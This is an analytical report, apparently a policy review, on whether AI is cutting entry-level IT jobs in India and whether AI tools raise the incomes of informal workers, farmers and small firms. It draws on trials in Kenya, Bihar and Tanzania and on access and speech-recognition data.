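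The boldest claims about customer support concern LimeChat and Haptik, two Indian companies that sell AI agents to other businesses. Aiyar (2026), in *AI reads the pink slip. Politicians don't*, writes that their agents handle 95% of customer queries and have cut staffing by 80%. His newspaper column cites no source, does not separate the two companies and does not say how many people lost work, so the claim needs checking. The two percentages are compatible, though. If a fifth of the staff now handle a twentieth of the queries, each remaining query takes about four times as long as the old average, which is plausible if the agents leave the hard ones to people.

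### Other explanations for the fall

The timing of the hiring slowdown fits pandemic overhiring better than it fits AI. Net hiring at a sample of large IT companies tracked by ICRA, an Indian credit-rating agency, peaked at about 124,000 in the last quarter of 2021, as clients rushed to put their business online. It then fell every quarter and turned negative in the last quarter of 2022. ChatGPT was released two months into that quarter. Milind Lakkad, then head of personnel at TCS, told Outlook Business that the company was still drawing on the many people it had hired in FY22 and FY23. The 80% fall in graduate hiring reported by Xpheno is therefore measured from an unusually high year, and a comparison with the years before the pandemic would be fairer. But a surplus from 2022 should have worn off by now, and overhiring becomes a less convincing explanation each year that hiring stays low.

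The companies themselves prefer to blame weak demand abroad. Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) puts exports at $246 billion of the industry's $315 billion revenue in FY26, so caution among American or European clients soon reduces jobs in Bengaluru. In October Infosys cut its forecast of revenue growth for the year to between 1% and 2%. Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight told Business Standard that headcount at the five largest companies was still growing roughly in line with revenue, as one would expect if demand were the main constraint. In the wider industry, revenue grew 6.1% and headcount 2.3%, so revenue per worker rose by nearly 4%. AI could explain that increase, but so could higher prices or a shift to better-paid work.

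But AI can itself cause what Indian suppliers experience as weak demand. A client whose own programmers work faster with AI may send less work to India or insist on a lower price. Entrepreneur India's *From TCS to TechM, Headcount Declines Echo Vembu’s IT Hiring Concerns* reported that Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, partly blames weaker hiring on the rising cost of AI and data-centre infrastructure.

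Some of the jobs have probably moved from outsourcing firms to their clients. Many multinationals now run their own offices in India, known as global capability centres, to do work they once bought from firms like TCS. Nasscom calls these centres one of the industry's growth engines, and The Hans India's *Indian IT firms continue to hire despite AI-led automation* credited them in October 2025 with easing the pressure on hiring. This shift would help explain how the industry can grow while its largest suppliers do not. For a new graduate, a job at a bank's own office in Bengaluru is as good a start as a job at Infosys, but only if the centre hires beginners, and none of these sources gives the number of graduates the centres take on.

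American visa rules look like a minor factor. Shinde (2026) reports in *TCS onboards 10,000 freshers in Q2 FY27; plans to hire on demand* that TCS's spending on subcontractors rose from 5.9% to 6.8% of revenue in a single quarter, possibly because of visa restrictions. The restrictions affect who does the work in America, and if Indian companies can send fewer people there, they might do more of the work at home, which would create junior jobs in India. A year earlier, most of the companies had said the restrictions would make little difference to them.

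Technical hiring fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024 at the multinationals Raymond and Dillon studied. They estimate that Copilot explains about 10% of the fall under the most cautious assumptions, 19% under moderate ones, and 51% if every firm that bought it reacted as strongly as those that bought it earlier because of the review. About half or more of the decline therefore had other causes. Nobody has done the same calculation for Indian companies.

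Separating AI's effect on entry-level hiring from other causes would take monthly hiring figures by company, role and seniority, along with the date on which each company, and ideally each client, started using AI. If AI is the cause, junior coding jobs should fall soon after adoption, relative to both senior coding jobs and other junior jobs in the same company. If weak demand is the cause, hiring should fall at companies that lose revenue, whether or not they use AI. If work is moving to the multinationals' centres, beginners' jobs should increase there. The number of people on a typical contract would be especially useful, because it would distinguish a company that needs fewer people for the same work from one that has less work. Indian IT firms must have these figures for billing, but they have little reason to publish them.

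### Would cheaper software create more jobs?

Optimists expect the fall to reverse. In Mishra and colleagues' account, companies first cut support departments such as personnel and legal. Then the productivity effect from Acemoglu and Restrepo's model takes over, as cheaper software brings in more orders and the teams that earn revenue grow. Eventually new AI products raise employment everywhere. This depends on competition, since a monopoly could keep the savings as profit. TCS chief executive K Krithivasan also disputes that AI will reduce white-collar jobs, according to NDTV Profit's *The AI Hiring Paradox*. His company's annual AI revenue is now running at $3.1 billion, more than a tenth of its total, though some of this may replace older work.

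If AI let seven people do the work of ten, the industry would have to do about 43% more work to employ as many people as before. That would take six years if the volume of work grew by 6.1% a year, the rate at which revenue grew in FY26. Falling prices would shorten that time, because clients would get more software for each dollar, and further improvements in AI would lengthen it.

Mishra and colleagues support their forecast with the labour force survey, in which employment in computer programming and consultancy rose from 3.8 million in 2021–22 to 5.2 million in 2023–24. That rise of more than a third is hard to reconcile with the hiring slump of those years and may partly reflect who was sampled. The data also end before AI agents arrived. Business Standard reports that Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University expects the opposite, a net loss of nearly 2 million Indian jobs over five years.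 Neither forecast has much Indian data behind it yet.

Even if the optimists are right about the total number of jobs, beginners could lose out. Earlier experiments suggest that Copilot helps novices most with individual tasks, yet demand at the firms Raymond and Dillon studied shifted towards experienced people. Companies that want senior engineers in 2035 will need to train some juniors now, but each can hope that a competitor will do it.

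### Does automation weaken growth through cheap-labour exports?

IHF also claims that countries can no longer rely on exporting cheap labour because automation holds wages down. In an invented example, a task costs a foreign bank $50 in its own employees' time. In Bengaluru it costs $15 in pay and another $10 to manage from a distance, so the bank saves $25 by sending it to India. If AI halves the time the task takes in both places, the bank's own cost drops to $25 and the Indian cost to $17.50, because managing from a distance still costs $10. The saving falls to $7.50, and any pay rise in Bengaluru would reduce it further. If AI does the whole task, wages no longer matter and the bank has no reason to send the work to India.

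AI could also reduce the cost of working at a distance. Raymond and Dillon point out that it can translate, explain a client's specifications and guide engineers through unfamiliar code, which should help offshore staff most. If that cost fell from $10 to $2, the bank would save $15.50, which is much better for India than $7.50 but still less than before. Raymond and Dillon found no sign of hiring moving towards India, but their margin of error was wide enough that they could easily have missed it.

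There is little evidence that automation is already holding wages down. Outlook Business reported that Wipro had offered some waiting recruits lower starting pay than it had promised, but a surplus of graduates after the boom would explain that as well as AI does. Mishra and colleagues found that wages at roughly 750 IT companies rose from 37% of revenue in FY21 to 49% in FY25. The total wage bill could hide stagnant pay for beginners, but its growing share of revenue doesn't suggest that automation is displacing labour across the industry, and export revenue hasn't collapsed.

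It is also unclear how much this could slow national growth. According to Business Today, the World Bank reported in August 2026 that the sectors most exposed to AI hold relatively few jobs in developing countries. But those jobs pay well. The bank had earlier found that AI-exposed occupations make up 22% of jobs in South Asia and 42% of wages, although people are likely to remain essential in about 70% of those jobs.

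Chakravorti forecasts lost wages of $12 billion a year, about 0.3% of India's roughly $4 trillion economy. That figure leaves out losses to businesses that depend on IT workers' spending. Ranjan (2026) also fears these losses in *India's AI Employment Paradox*.

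## Does AI raise the incomes of farmers, artisans and very small firms?

Few studies have measured how AI affects the incomes of the people IHF wants to help. The best-known trial, with small businesses in Kenya, found no gain on average and losses among the weaker firms. Phone and video advice has raised some farmers' harvests and profits, but those services came before generative AI. A large trial of an AI successor runs until March 2027. Much of the other good news, including Venkatesan's account of GAME's work, is about time saved rather than income.

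A self-employed person's income is their profit, which is what customers pay minus materials, rent, loans and other business costs. An AI tool can save hours, or even bring in customers, without increasing that profit. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook*, a February 2026 guide from a research network that specialises in randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, notes that data on how much people use a tool cannot show whether it improved their lives, and that completed studies are still scarce.

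### The Kenyan trial of an AI business adviser

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 640 business owners in Kenya, run between May and November 2023. The businesses included farms, restaurants, clothing shops and car washes. Half the owners could ask GPT-4 anything about their business over WhatsApp, as often as they liked. The researchers had instructed it to act as a Kenyan business adviser. The other half got business-training guides from the International Labour Organization, according to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works. Over about two and a half months, the researchers surveyed both groups about their revenues and profits.

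On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. But owners whose businesses had been in the weaker half before the trial did nearly 10% worse than similar owners without the assistant, while those in the stronger half may have done over 15% better. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in Management Science, reports the gap between the two halves with more confidence than the gain for the stronger half. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, states the 15% gain without that caution.

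The weaker and stronger halves asked similar questions and got similar answers, some of them generic ("lower your prices", "invest in advertising") and some specific to the business. The weaker owners tended to follow the generic advice, which can lose them money. A hypothetical shop that buys items for 40 shillings each and sells 100 a week at 50 makes 1,000 shillings a week. If the owner cuts the price by 10%, to 45, the margin halves, and she has to sell 200 items a week to make the same money. The stronger owners picked ideas that suited their businesses. One car-wash owner started selling cold sodas to waiting customers, and the owner of an internet café rented out gaming accessories.

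This explanation is less certain than the result. The assistant was assigned at random, but the owners chose which advice to follow. A struggling owner may cut prices because she is already short of customers, and she might have done badly with the specific advice too.

Studies of narrower tasks have found the opposite pattern. *AI for social good*, a J-PAL review by Marsheck, describes research on customer-support agents in the Philippines and the United States who used a chatbot's suggested replies. The less skilled agents improved most, and the quality of the most skilled agents' work dipped slightly. An agent can send a suggested reply with little change, whereas a shopkeeper has to judge whether a suggestion makes sense for her shop.

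This distinction applies to GAME's tools. Writing product descriptions, translating and making pictures are narrow tasks, and an owner can roughly judge the results. Pricing is an open-ended decision, the kind on which Kenya's weaker businesses seem to have lost money.

GPT-4 is also a very old model now, and a current one with access to a shop's accounts would probably give fewer generic answers. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the experiment was "just a few tweaks away" from something that would help the overwhelming majority of people, and that adding human coaches might be one of the tweaks. He put the running cost at only a few dollars per person. Even a tiny average gain would justify that cost, which is a reason to look beyond averages. If the poorer half of the owners lose 10% and the other half gain 15%, the average gain is 2.5%, and a funder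 could call the programme a success even though it had left the poorer half worse off.

### Trials since then

Low-cost business training by phone had a discouraging record before chatbots. *Short Messages Fall Short for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Mehmood 2024) reports disappointing results from a test of a text-message course with 4,700 Kenyan business owners. More personal help tends to work better, according to Marsheck, and AI could make it cheap. On a Chinese e-commerce site, an AI tool used live data on new sellers' shops to pick training materials for them. These sellers earned higher revenues than sellers without any training. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the AI's choice of materials from that of the training itself, and higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean higher profit.

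AI can also help a small firm whose owner never uses it. In Egypt, a lender used an AI credit score based partly on borrowers' personality traits. Marsheck reports that the score helped direct larger loans to businesses likely to grow with more capital, and flagged others whose profits were unlikely to rise. An owner in the second group may be better off without the bigger loan, even if she wants it.

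Several trials now under way involve firms more like those in India's informal economy. Cirera and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, are studying 600 unregistered firms in Jakarta and one other big city. A quarter get an AI assistant, a quarter get ordinary business-management software, a quarter get both and the rest get neither, so the trial can show whether AI adds anything to the software. The researchers will ask the firms about sales and profits, with a final survey in 2027.

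*The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana, 2026) describes an ongoing test in Tanzania of an AI assistant that people reach by calling a toll-free number and speaking Kiswahili. Callers don't need a smartphone or the ability to read. The researchers assigned 3,000 business owners and would-be owners to the assistant, to recorded lessons about credit, to both or to neither. Those with the assistant got five free calls a month for six months. The main outcomes are borrowing, financial knowledge and confidence. The researchers will also measure weekly income, but they consider any effect on it exploratory because the period is so short. People assigned to both services had trouble reaching the assistant because of where it was in the phone menu.

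*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial in Kampala of an AI mentor that helps entrepreneurs understand their customers and find more of them. J-PAL's *AI Saathi* page describes a pilot in Pakistan with 200 clients of a rural support programme. An assistant that requires no literacy will give 50 of them business advice, 50 emotional support and 50 both, while the other 50 will get nothing. *Raising Retail Productivity through Data Pooling* is a trial with 1,000 small shops, some of which get recommendations, based on the records of comparable shops, on what to stock and where to buy it. The Pakistani pilot and the shop trial both include profit among their outcomes.

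Some of these trials are small enough to miss gains that would matter to a poor family. A trial with n people in each of two groups can usually detect a difference reliably only if it is at least 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely results vary from person to person. With 300 people in each group, the minimum is 0.23, the figure Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana give for Tanzania. With 150, as in Indonesia, it is 0.32, and with 50, as in Pakistan, it is 0.56.

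In Kenya, a gap of a little over 0.20 standard deviations corresponded to about 25% of a firm's revenues and profits. If that conversion roughly holds elsewhere, a comparison of two Indonesian groups could reliably detect only changes of around 40% or more, and the Pakistani pilot only changes of around 70% or more. Researchers can detect smaller changes by combining groups and surveying people repeatedly. Still, a tool that raised profits by a tenth could easily show "no significant effect" in such trials. The average result in Kenya also doesn't rule out a modest gain or loss.

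### Advice for farmers

More trials have tested remote advice with farmers than AI with traders. Farmers in India need such advice because extension agents, or farm advisers, are scarce. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports that India has fewer than one for every 750 farmers.

The most encouraging Indian result comes from training videos for farmers. In 2014 researchers worked with the non-profit Digital Green and the government of Bihar to add short how-to films to the training sessions of local self-help groups. A year later, farmers with access to the films had 12–18% higher yields and 9–24% higher estimated profits than farmers who got the usual advice, according to IFMR and Krea University's *Building AI for Public Good* (2026), a collection of work by Indian research centres. The effects were smaller after two years.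 Digital Green has since taken the approach to 7.2 million farmers, according to J-PAL's *Video-based support for small-scale farmers around the world*.

Phone advice has had more mixed results. IFMR and Krea University report that a voice service in Gujarat led farmers to use more of the inputs and practices it recommended, but neither yields nor profits rose in the short run. Better seed and pesticide cost money, so a farmer who follows good advice can spend more without making more profit.

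J-PAL's *Phone-based technology for agricultural information delivery* describes a trial in which a Kenyan sugar company sent its growers text messages. In the first season, the messages cost 30 cents per grower and raised yields by about 8% and growers' incomes by $54 on average. They had no effect in the second season. The researchers suggest that the farmers or the weather may have differed, or that the company's management troubles interfered. If the two seasons count equally, the average gain is $27 per season, 90 times the cost of the messages.

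The usual argument for digital advice is that it helps each farmer only a little but costs almost nothing. AgriFocus Africa's *Harnessing the benefits of digital agriculture for smallholder farmers in East Africa* makes this argument about six text-message programmes that reached 128,000 farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. An opinion piece in Devex, a news service on international aid, reports more than 15 randomised trials in eight countries and cites a pooled analysis in which such services improved crop yields overall. It also notes that some early services, including one in Burkina Faso, had limited effects. A few extra dollars per farmer each season is a good return for a funder, but it would hardly transform a farmer's life, which is closer to the aim implied by IHF's name.

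Advocates expect AI to do better because a farmer can ask about her own field instead of getting the same message as everyone else. Digital Green's Farmer.Chat answers questions by text, voice or photograph. It has nearly 600,000 users in 120 countries, according to *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* by 60 Decibels, a firm that surveys the customers of social enterprises. For its *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), the firm interviewed 450 Kenyan users by phone. Of these, 96% said the app had improved their way of farming, and 78% said it had made their season much better.

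These farmers chose to use the app, and the survey had no comparison group. Half of them had a university or polytechnic education, so they were hardly typical. The interviewers asked farmers what they had last asked the app and what they had done as a result, and the firm compared their answers with the app's recommendation. About two-thirds had acted, and 49% of their actions matched the recommendation wholly or in part, so roughly a third of the users had followed the app's latest advice at least in part. This doesn't contradict their answers about the season, because that question covered everything the app had told them, but farmers' gratitude seems to be a poor guide to how much an app has changed what they do.

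Collis and colleagues helped run a programme that built five AI advice services in Kenya and Bihar, including Farmer.Chat. They report a similar survey of more than 800 farmers, in which satisfaction was again high. Half of the farmers who had not acted on the advice said they lacked the money or could not get the inputs. A better chatbot would change little for these farmers. (A later section covers such obstacles.) Collis and colleagues say the effects on yields and livelihoods still need rigorous evaluation.

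Abate is leading an evaluation of this kind, described in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (2025). His team has divided 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, into four equal groups. Farmers in one group get help to install and use Farmer.Chat, those in another see a video meant to raise their ambitions, those in a third get both, and the rest get neither. The trial will cover about 3,000 farmers over two growing seasons. The primary outcomes are use of advice, farming practices and decision-making, and the secondary outcomes are harvests and income. The trial should give the first good answer on whether Farmer.Chat makes farmers better off. Digital Green's success with videos is only a weak reason to expect that it does, since in Bihar people watched the videos together, at meetings of a group they already belonged to.

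### Forecasts

A weather forecast is a simpler product than an adviser. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers. They didn't necessarily earn more as a result, because a forecast can raise a farmer's income only if it leads to a better decision.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a farmer can sow at the first rain or wait two weeks. If the rain continues, sowing early earns him 30,000 rupees. If it stops, he has to buy seed again and earns 20,000. Waiting earns him 26,000 either way. The rain continues in two years out of three, so sowing early earns him about 26,700 on average, and without a forecast he will sow early.

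A perfect forecast lets the farmer sow early in the good years and wait in the others, which raises his average by 2,000 rupees a year, to about 28,700. If the forecast is right four times in five, he will sometimes wait when he should have sown early and sometimes sow early and lose his seed, so his gain falls to about 1,100 rupees. A forecast that is right two times in three would still gain him about 440 rupees a year.

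When this weaker forecast predicts a dry spell, the rain still continues half the time. He would then earn 25,000 rupees on average by sowing early and 26,000 by waiting, so he gains 1,000 rupees by waiting in the four years out of nine when it predicts a dry spell. A forecast is worthless to him only if it is right less than about 57% of the time.

 

There is better evidence on floods than on the monsoon. In Bihar, researchers tested AI flood alerts from Google, which trained volunteers passed on to their communities. IFMR and Krea University report that households there took more precautions and had medical costs 30% lower than households in comparison communities. They estimate health benefits of between $12 and $273 for every dollar spent, a range so wide that only the lower end is much use for planning. The volunteers, who received incentives, were essential because they reached people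 who could not read or had no smartphone. The alerts protected what families already had, which may matter as much as higher earnings to a household near the poverty line.

### Artisans and women traders

GAME's work with nearly 100,000 women-owned micro-enterprises is the largest Indian example IHF's founder can point to. But Urs's account covers only the time saved on tasks such as building an online catalogue, so the effect on earnings is unknown.

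Saving time raises an owner's income only if she can use that time for paid work. A woman who has been turning away orders can use 20 spare hours to fill them. If she has too few customers, the same 20 hours earn her nothing unless the new catalogue attracts more. She may still value the rest or the time with her children, and IHF's planned index might count that as flourishing, but this benefit is different from the higher incomes the institute was set up to pursue.

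A large survey suggests that this pattern is common. Malik, Naz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,072 women entrepreneurs in low- and middle-income countries for the Cherie Blair Foundation for Women's report *Adopted, not embedded*. Among respondents, 69% said AI had saved them time, but only 18% reported lower costs. Of the women who used AI for bookkeeping, finance or operations, 45% reported higher sales or revenue, compared with 25% of those who used it only for other things, such as marketing.

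Malik and colleagues call this gap their most important practical insight and recommend moving women towards using AI for bookkeeping and operations. But a business with books worth automating is probably already larger and better run, and might have grown anyway. The foundation's partners on the report include Intuit, which sells accounting software. The respondents were mostly women already comfortable online, and 82% of them used AI, so the results are weak evidence about a weaver who doesn't use it.

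IFMR and Krea University describe a project in Rajasthan that taught craft communities to use ChatGPT to make pictures of possible products. The artisans post the pictures on social media and make samples only of the designs people like. The organisers say this has cut working-capital costs (the money tied up in running the business) by nearly 15%. They do not say how many artisans took part or how they measured the saving.

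Even if the figure is right, the effect on income could be small. In another invented example, an artisan who normally ties up 20,000 borrowed rupees, at 24% interest a year, would borrow 3,000 less and save 720 rupees a year. The larger benefit might be fewer unsold products, but the organisers do not report this separately. They also say AI has directly raised artisans' incomes at some of the craft companies they support, but give no amounts.

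### Paid data work

AI also creates some work, because speech and translation systems need recordings and labelled examples. Karya, an Indian social enterprise, pays villagers to produce these on their phones, in their own languages. Karya was one of Digital Green's partners on Farmer.Chat, and Collis and colleagues credit it with helping to tune the models and build part of the speech recognition.

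Karya advertises pay of at least $5 an hour, many times what most rural work in India pays. The effect on a family's income depends on how many hours of work Karya can offer. At $5 an hour, a worker would earn $100 from a single 20-hour project, or $1,200 a year from 20 hours a month. No public, independent study appears to compare the yearly incomes of Karya's workers with those of similar people.

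Two Indian trials of similar phone-based work measured who took the jobs. IFMR and Krea University report that in West Bengal, offering women data-entry work they could do at home, at hours they chose, drew many more of them into paid work and made them more likely to take jobs outside the home later. In Bihar, where researchers offered app-based work to rural households, reserving it for women doubled the number of women who took it up. When the work was open to both sexes and paid well, men tended to take it. Reserving jobs for women may therefore change who in a family earns the money more than how much the family earns, though earning it herself can matter a good deal to the woman.

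In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, data work is a new task, and new tasks always raise demand for labour. But the work may not last. Once a speech system understands Bhojpuri well, for example, its developers will need fewer recordings of it.

### Time, decisions and money

The table compares the studies that have results. Only some of them tested AI.

| Study | People and tool | Comparison | Result |
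|---|---|---|---|
| Otis and colleagues | Kenyan business owners, AI adviser | Random, against training guides | No average change in profit; weaker firms lost, stronger ones may have gained |
| Marsheck | New Chinese online sellers, training picked by AI | Sellers without training | Higher revenue |
| IFMR and Krea University | Bihar farmers, videos (not AI) | Usual farm advice | Profits up 9–24% after a year |
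| IFMR and Krea University | Gujarat farmers, phone advice (not AI) | Farmers without the service | Changed practices, no short-run rise in profit |
| J-PAL | Kenyan cane growers, text messages (not AI) | Growers without messages | Income up $54 in one season, no effect in the next |
| IFMR and Krea University | Bihar households, AI flood alerts | Communities without the programme | Medical costs 30% lower |
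| 60 Decibels | Kenyan farmers, Farmer.Chat | None | Most report better farming |
| Malik and colleagues | Women entrepreneurs, various AI tools | None | 69% report saving time, 18% lower costs |
| Urs | Women-owned micro-enterprises in India, AI tools | None | Tasks take hours instead of weeks |

Studies without a comparison group report the most positive results, but they mostly measure time saved or satisfaction. Studies that compared financial outcomes with those of a comparison group found gains for some people in some seasons, partly because each step towards higher income can fail separately. A farmer may save a trip to the adviser's office but still choose the wrong seed. She may choose the right seed but be unable to afford it, or harvest more but get a lower price because her neighbours also harvested more.

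The AI tools with better results also did narrower tasks. The flood alerts warned people that water was coming, and the Chinese system picked a lesson. The Kenyan assistant gave owners a list of plausible ideas to choose from, and those with weaker businesses seem to have chosen badly. Two or three studies are too few to establish a rule, but they give IHF reason to test narrow tools alongside general chatbots, and to record profits separately for the people who start out poorest.

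## What keeps AI from reaching informal workers?

The Rockefeller Foundation's launch release gives IHF's answer: "The binding constraint is diffusion, not capability." This is probably right for a shopkeeper in Delhi who owns a smartphone and speaks standard Hindi. It is less convincing for rural women who have no phone of their own, speakers of dialects that AI handles badly, and workers held back mainly by debt, too little land or too few customers.

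### What makes a constraint binding

The phrase "binding constraint" comes from mathematics, where a constraint binds if relaxing it slightly would improve the result. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, applied the idea to poor countries. They wanted governments to remove the obstacle that does the most harm instead of working through a long list of reforms. In their model, each obstacle has a number, λ, equal to the direct gain in welfare from easing it a little. If an obstacle isn't holding anything back, its λ is zero. High taxes on foreign borrowing, for example, hardly matter in a country where few people want to invest.

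Easing one obstacle can make another worse. An AI adviser that persuades a farmer to buy better seed may leave him poorer if he has to borrow from a moneylender to pay for it. Hausmann and his co-authors recommend starting with the largest λ partly because side effects are then less likely to cancel the gain.

Suppose an AI tool helps a farmer only if she has access to it, it understands her, and she can afford to follow its advice. Out of 100 farmers, 60 have access, the tool understands 80, and 50 can afford to act. If these conditions are independent, 24 farmers benefit (100 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5). That number would rise to 30 if the tool understood everyone, 40 if everyone had access, and 48 if everyone could afford to act. Money is the tightest constraint in this invented example, but access and understanding still matter, so "diffusion, not capability" is a stronger claim than "diffusion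 more than capability".

Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner later listed signs of a binding constraint in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (2008). People should be going to some trouble to get around it, easing it should bring a visible improvement, and those who depend least on whatever is scarce should be doing best. If IHF is right, helping workers use an existing AI tool should raise their incomes more than giving them a better model without help, but IHF cites no comparison of the two.

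Even so, many people in international development agree with IHF. At India's AI summit in February, Janet Zhou of the Gates Foundation called adoption the biggest gap, according to Business Standard's *Adoption, not innovation, biggest gap in AI rollout* (2026). Shalini Unnikrishnan of Boston Consulting Group, which advises clients on adoption, described a rule of thumb that puts 10% of the work of AI in algorithms, 20% in changing processes and 70% in capacity and adoption. Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard. Look at India* (2025) cites academic research by Jeffrey Ding on why countries that spread a technology widely tend to gain more than those that invent it. But Ding studies national power, and a nation can gain a great deal from AI in its large firms even if the technology never reaches informal workers such as weavers.

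The release defines diffusion as reorganising work, dislodging information gatekeepers and building institutions. This covers nearly everything except the AI model itself, which makes IHF's claim about diffusion hard to refute. If a bank refuses to lend to a weaver, IHF could call that a missing institution. Mercer-Blackman similarly complained in *Constraints to growth* that the Hausmann method, as development banks use it, seldom yields priorities because analysts can present almost any problem as a major constraint. The claim is more useful if diffusion means getting existing tools to people and helping them use them, with credit, land and demand counted separately.

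### Phones, the internet and AI use

The best figures on access come from the Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation's *Results of Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025). Its interviewers visited nearly 35,000 households between January and March 2025. The table covers people aged 15 and over. The smartphone row shows phone ownership multiplied by the share of owners who have a smartphone.

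| | Rural men | Rural women | Urban men | Urban women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own a mobile phone | 81% | 48% | 90% | 72% |
| Own a smartphone | 64% | 37% | 80% | 62% |
| Used the internet in the past three months | 72% | 58% | 86% | 74% |
| Sent a message with a file or picture in the past three months | 67% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

In the countryside, 82% of households have at least one smartphone, but only about 37% of women own one. At least a fifth of rural women went online without owning a smartphone, probably mostly on a relative's. A woman who borrows her husband's phone in the evening can't ask an AI assistant about a customer's order at noon, and she may not want to ask about money on his phone at all. The last row matters for farming apps because a farmer who can't send a picture can't show the app a diseased leaf.

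But access is improving quickly. Among rural women aged 15 to 29, the share using the internet rose from 73% in 2022–23 to 90% in 2025. The survey counted anyone who went online at least once in three months as a user, and people reported their own skills. It is less useful for comparing states because the ministry designed the sample for national estimates and urges caution with state figures.

Far fewer people use AI than use the internet, and they are mostly not the informal workers IHF wants to help. India is the second-largest user of Anthropic's model Claude, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks No. 2 in AI Usage*, but its population is very large. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 puts India's share of Claude use at 0.27 times its share of the working-age population. Coding made up more than half of India's use, compared with about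 a third worldwide. Since programmers cluster in a few cities such as Bengaluru and Hyderabad, use is probably very uneven between states too. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so figures for ChatGPT or Gemini might be less skewed.

These patterns fit IHF's account, because the same model is available in Bengaluru and in a village in Bihar. But they would look much the same if AI were more useful to programmers than to farmers. *Interactions of Artificial Intelligence with India's Labour Market* sorts the Indian economy into four structural categories and assesses how exposed each sector is to AI. Its view is close to IHF's. In sectors that employ many people at low productivity, the paper finds little risk of displacement for now and identifies workers missing out on the gains as the greater concern.

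### What NITI Aayog found

NITI Aayog's *AI for Inclusive Societal Development*, the October 2025 roadmap that gave the figure of 490 million informal workers, describes Samar, a carpenter in Delhi who has a basic smartphone but reads with difficulty. Government websites have dense text and complicated forms, rarely support his dialect, and require a phone number linked to Aadhaar, the national identity system. The nearest centre that could help him is hours away, so a visit costs him a day's income.

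Samar is one of several profiles that NITI Aayog built with the consultancy Deloitte from fieldwork, interviews and existing research. They identified about 55 kinds of worker and studied eight closely, including farmers, artisans, electricians and home health aides. They traced the workers' difficulties to four barriers.

| Barrier | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of trust | Bindu, a health aide, has no formal proof of her experience, and clients pay her late | Digital credentials, and contracts that pay automatically as she completes the work |
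| Services that are hard to reach and use | Samar can't get through government websites | Voice assistants that speak his dialect and fill in forms |
| Lack of knowledge and skills | Lata, a weaver, needs to find out why her threads keep breaking | An AI assistant that knows about looms, dyes and buyers, and AI tutors |
| Outdated tools and processes | Rekha, a farmer, knows about modern tools but can't afford them | Cheap sensors, small robots and rented exoskeletons |

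To deliver these remedies, NITI Aayog proposes a national mission called Digital ShramSetu, roughly "labour bridge", with the prime minister in the chair and pilots in eight to ten states. It wants informal workers' average income to rise from about $1,800 a year in 2025 to $5,500 in 2035, which requires growth of nearly 12% a year. At present growth rates, it expects them to reach only about $6,000 by 2047. (The starting point is odd. NITI Aayog also puts these workers' productivity at $5 an hour, and at that rate anyone would produce $1,800 in 360 hours, or nine ordinary working weeks.)

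The profiles illustrate the barriers but don't show how many workers face each one, so we can't tell from them which barrier most limits AI's reach. They do cast some doubt on IHF's sentence, because NITI Aayog treats the capability that informal workers need as unfinished. It expects its technologies to become viable at scale only over the next decade, and it assumes that hardware prices will fall by about 80% in five years. It also asks for funding for dialect speech recognition and for models that work offline.

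Some of its remedies also don't address the underlying problem. An automatic contract would get Bindu paid on time, but only if the family that hires her signs one. If they can easily find another aide who doesn't insist on it, she is in much the same position as before. Rekha's problem is mostly a lack of money. The subsidies and rental schemes that NITI Aayog proposes for people like her might help her more than the AI in the tools.

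### Can the tools understand the workers?

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words the person said. This counts every error equally, however much it matters. Suppose a farmer asks whether to "spray 20 millilitres in 15 litres of water". Missing the word "of" would give an error rate of 12.5%, or one error in eight words, and so would mistaking 15 litres for 50. The first error is harmless, but after the second, a farmer who followed the reply could spray at less than a third of the right strength.

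How well speech recognition works in Hindi depends a good deal on who is speaking and about what. For *LAHAJA* (2024), Javed and colleagues recorded 132 Hindi speakers from 83 districts and found that existing commercial and open systems did poorly. Their own system did much better, but its accuracy fell for speakers from southern and north-eastern India, especially when they used names and technical terms. Current systems are probably better, but farmers' questions often include the names of pests, seed varieties and chemicals, so accuracy on those questions may be well below the average.

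Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) transcribes speech in more than 1,600 languages, including many that earlier systems didn't support. For 78% of them, it gets fewer than 10% of characters wrong. This is a big advance, but a small share of wrong characters can affect many words. If one character in ten were wrong at random, about 41% of five-letter words would contain a mistake (1 − 0.9⁵). The true share would be lower because real errors tend to cluster, and many languages have error rates far below 10%. A language model can also work out a garbled word from the rest of the sentence or ask the speaker to repeat it.

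Results from IndQA, a test OpenAI published in November 2025, suggest that a model can write fluent Tamil or Bengali and still miss local knowledge that an Indian customer would take for granted. The test has 2,278 questions about Indian life and culture, which Indian experts wrote in 12 languages. GPT-5, the best model at the time, scored about 35%. OpenAI deliberately kept questions that its earlier models got wrong, so the score is a poor measure of how often a model fails on ordinary questions, and newer models should do better.

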